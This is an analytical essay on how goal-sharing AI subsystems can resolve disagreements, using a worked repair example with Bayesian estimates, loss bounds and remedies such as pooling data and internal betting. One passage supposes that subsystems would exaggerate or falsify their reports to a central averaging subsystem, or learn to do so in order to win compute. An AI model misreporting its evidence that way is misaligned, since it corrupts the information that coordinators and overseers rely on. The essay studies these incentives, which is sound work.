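Suppose two subsystems, North and South, must each choose a method for the same kind of repair. Both know that method Y succeeds 60% of the time. Method X is new, and both start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. North has seen X succeed in 64 of 100 trials, and South has seen it succeed in 10 of 20. The rule from Aumann's coin example, (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives their estimates.

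| Evidence | Successes with X | Estimated success rate of X | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's | 64 of 100 | 65/102 = 0.637 | X |
| South's | 10 of 20 | 11/22 = 0.500 | Y |
| Pooled | 74 of 120 | 75/122 = 0.615 | X |

North and South have the same goal and the same prior, and neither has made a mistake, but they disagree about how to reach the goal. If they pool their data, both choose X. They also both choose X if they exchange exact estimates and each knows how many trials the other has run. Even then, they can't be sure that X is better, because the pooled data still leave about a 36% chance that its true success rate is below 60%.

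Whether North or South should switch depends on the other's sample size. If North doesn't know South's, it can't tell whether South's estimate of 0.5 comes from 20 trials, 200 or none. North should keep choosing X if South has run fewer than 38 trials and switch to Y if it has run more. South should switch to X only if North has run at least about 52.

A wrong guess about the other's sample size can lead both to the worse choice. If each assumes that the other ran the same number of trials as it did, North treats South's estimate as 50 successes in 100 trials and arrives at 115/202, or 0.569. South treats North's as 13 successes in 20 and arrives at 24/42, or 0.571. Both now choose Y, although their combined data favour X. Averaging their original estimates also gives 0.569 and leads to the same choice. They could avoid this mistake by including the sample size in each message.

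When messages are slow, South will use Y until it hears from North, and by the pooled estimate this means about 15 fewer successes in every 1,000 repairs. Finnveden and colleagues imagine institutions that spread to several solar systems, where a message from one to another would take years. South won't discover the mistake by itself, because it learns nothing about X while it uses Y. Its estimate of X stays at 0.5 however many repairs it makes.

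When South's decision is due before North's report can arrive, South should wait if the delay would lose fewer successes than the report would add on average. Given South's own 20 trials, a report on North's 100 has about a one-in-seven chance of changing South's choice to X, and would add an average of about 7 successes per 1,000 repairs. South's report would add only about 0.2 successes per 1,000 for North, because 20 trials would rarely change North's choice. If there is time for only one message, and both do equally many repairs, North should send it.

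### What a remaining disagreement can cost

Sometimes two subsystems have to act together before they agree, and one must give way. If their valuations are close, the one that gives way can't lose much by its own estimate. Suppose North and South each assign a value to every option, and their values for any option differ by at most ε. North's favourite is *x* and South's is *y*.

1. North's value for *y* is at least South's value for *y*, minus ε.
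2. South's value for *y* is at least its value for *x*, because *y* is its favourite.
3. South's value for *x* is at least North's value for *x*, minus ε.

Together, these mean that North values *y* at most 2ε less than *x*, so by its own estimate it loses at most 2ε by adopting South's choice. Hellman's bound led to the same conclusion for two plans and slightly different priors.

North would lose something, by its own estimate, if it adopted South's choice, and South would lose something, by its own estimate, if it adopted North's. These two losses add up to the gap between their values for *x* plus the gap between their values for *y*, so their total is also at most 2ε. At least one of them can therefore adopt the other's choice and lose no more than ε.

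In the repair example, the gap is 0.137 for X and zero for Y. North would lose 0.037 per repair by switching to Y, and South would lose 0.100 by switching to X, which adds up to 0.137.

A subsystem's expected loss from giving way depends on how far its estimate is from 0.6, which is a poor guide to how much evidence supports that estimate. If the subsystem with the smaller expected loss gave way, North would do so and both would use Y, even though North has five times as much data. By the pooled estimate, the expected loss from using Y is 0.015 per repair.

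This is arithmetic, so it holds for any two sets of valuations, rational or not. But it limits only the loss a subsystem expects, and both sets of valuations could be wrong.

### When the bound doesn't reassure

When the stakes are large, a tiny difference in probability can make ε large. Suppose an experiment would bring a benefit worth 100 but might destroy something worth a million. A cautious subsystem puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, and a bolder one puts it at 1 in 100,000. Their probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the cautious subsystem values the experiment at −900 and the bolder one at +90, so the cautious one expects to lose 900 if it gives way. Small losses can also add up. A loss of 0.015 per repair becomes 15,000 extra failures in a million repairs.

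Valuations may also diverge. Hellman proved that new evidence can't increase the distance between two priors if the reasoners update by Bayes' rule, but an AI system that changes its weights as it works might not update that way. Finnveden and colleagues accept that systems with somewhat different experiences could have "irresolvable disagreements", and that a system's judgement could depend on the order in which it encounters the arguments. They expect that designers could usually find and correct the cause. If designers can't, a cautious institution could choose an option that is safe but not the best, and keep its systems away from the question. When the disagreement is about facts, this could be a serious drawback, because the answer may determine which plan works.

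Feedback can correct bad valuations, but a track record helps little with decisions that a regime makes only once. Two subsystems could disagree sharply about such decisions indefinitely, even if both are well calibrated on routine work.

Suspicion of bias can also keep a disagreement going. *Aumann-agreement is common*, an online essay, argues that people often resolve a disagreement as soon as they notice its details, so lasting disagreements are mostly between people who distrust each other. Its example is politics, where people with conflicting goals have reason to misrepresent the facts. A shared goal would remove that reason, but each subsystem could still give its own shortcuts more weight than the other's. That was enough to keep the two simulating subsystems disagreeing after they had exchanged estimates.

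Subsystems with a shared goal can even have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a central subsystem averages the estimates from North and South and picks X if the average is above 0.6. Honest reports average 0.569, so it would pick Y. If North knows that its sample is much larger than South's and expects South to report 0.5, it can lie for the sake of the shared goal and get X chosen by reporting anything above 0.7. If South doesn't know the sample sizes, it has a similar reason to report less than 0.5. Once each expects the other to do this, the central subsystem can learn little about the evidence from their reports.

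The averaging rule creates this problem. If the central subsystem shares the prior, receives the actual counts and pools them correctly, it picks the best option given all the data, so a false report can't be expected to improve the result. Individual rewards could bring the problem back. If the central subsystem gave more compute to whichever subsystem reported the most promising project, and training favoured subsystems that won more compute, subsystems would learn to exaggerate, whatever their official goal was. These are arguments about incentives, and the repair example shows only that such incentives are possible.

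### What each remedy costs

The best remedy depends on why the subsystems disagree.

| Remedy | Main cost | Cause it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling data | Communication, and compute to process the data | Different evidence | Theorems for ideal reasoners, and some forecasting experiments with language models |
| Recomputing | Compute | Calculation errors | Arithmetic for independent errors, and mixed results with language models |
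| A rule on who decides | Losing the other party's evidence | Deadlines and slow messages | A theorem when one party knows everything the other does, otherwise argument |
| Internal betting | Waiting for outcomes | Different priors | Theorems for ideal reasoners, otherwise argument |

Pooling evidence is easy in the repair example, where each subsystem has to send only two numbers. It is much harder if the evidence is a million hours of video, or if experience has changed a subsystem's weights and left no other record. Reading the data may be harder than moving it. If a million copies each wrote one page a day, a copy would have to read a million pages a day to keep up. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes firms that give every copy's knowledge "due consideration". Such firms would need an enormous amount of compute or very good summaries. But whoever writes the summaries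 has to decide what matters, which brings back the original problem.

Recomputing helps when two subsystems have the same data but one has made an error. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) describes the general trade-off. Cheaper compute makes it easier to work out an answer from scratch, but cheaper storage and bandwidth make it easier to look up an answer someone else has found, which takes almost no effort. A regime would probably pass on most results and recompute only those with high stakes or signs of error.

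Taking the majority answer from repeated runs quickly reduces random errors. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine runs is wrong about 0.09% of the time. For high-stakes decisions, Finnveden and colleagues propose starting many fresh copies of the original system and giving each one a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. This would expose judgements that depend on how the case is presented, but not mistakes that come from the weights, because all the copies would make them.

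A rule on who decides needs very little communication or compute. Samet's principle fully justifies deferring to another party only if that party knows everything one knows. North doesn't meet this condition, since it hasn't seen South's 20 trials. But those trials are worth only about 0.2 successes per 1,000 repairs to North, so a rule that let North decide for both would do almost as well as pooling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a central source could make judgement calls on unclear questions for every part of the institution to follow. An institution could avoid relying on a single source by having several that settle their differences before anyone acts. For parts that lose contact for a long time, it could set a procedure in advance for resolving any differences that develop.

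But their method of protecting the goal conflicts with Samet's principle. They would have less-informed versions of a system check better-informed ones, because a version that has learned little has had little chance to drift from the goal. On questions of fact, the better-informed version should prevail. A regime would therefore need to distinguish questions of fact from questions about the goal. That could be difficult, because new evidence and changed values can both lead a subsystem to propose a surprising plan.

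Betting could show which subsystem predicts better without anyone having to judge their reasoning. But ideal subsystems with a common prior would have no reason to bet with each other, because the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem also applies to bets. Suppose North offers to pay 0.57 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next trial of X succeeds. At first, each side expects to gain about 0.07, but South can infer from the offer that North has seen encouraging results. If both were still eager to bet after learning all they could from each other's offers, a designer could infer that they had different priors, had made errors or distrusted each other.

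An internal market could also spread information through its prices. According to Bonanno and Nehring, if reasoners with a common prior have common knowledge of a suitable summary of everyone's probabilities, such as the average, their probabilities must all be equal. A market price might serve as such a summary, so a subsystem would not need a separate report from each of the others.

Money means little to subsystems with the same goal, so they would have to bet something like influence over future decisions. In a simple scheme, the regime multiplies each subsystem's share of influence by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose two subsystems start with equal shares and give an event probabilities of 70% and 50%. If it happens, their shares become 7/12 and 5/12. A Bayesian who started out equally confident in two models that gave those probabilities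 would also end up with weights of 7/12 and 5/12.

The scheme can therefore work even when the subsystems have different priors and no private evidence to exchange, but it needs outcomes and can be slow. If North and South kept betting on X at their original estimates, and X's true success rate were 61.5%, North's share would take about 180 trials on average to reach 100 times South's. They could settle their disagreement sooner by pooling the 120 trials they have already run.
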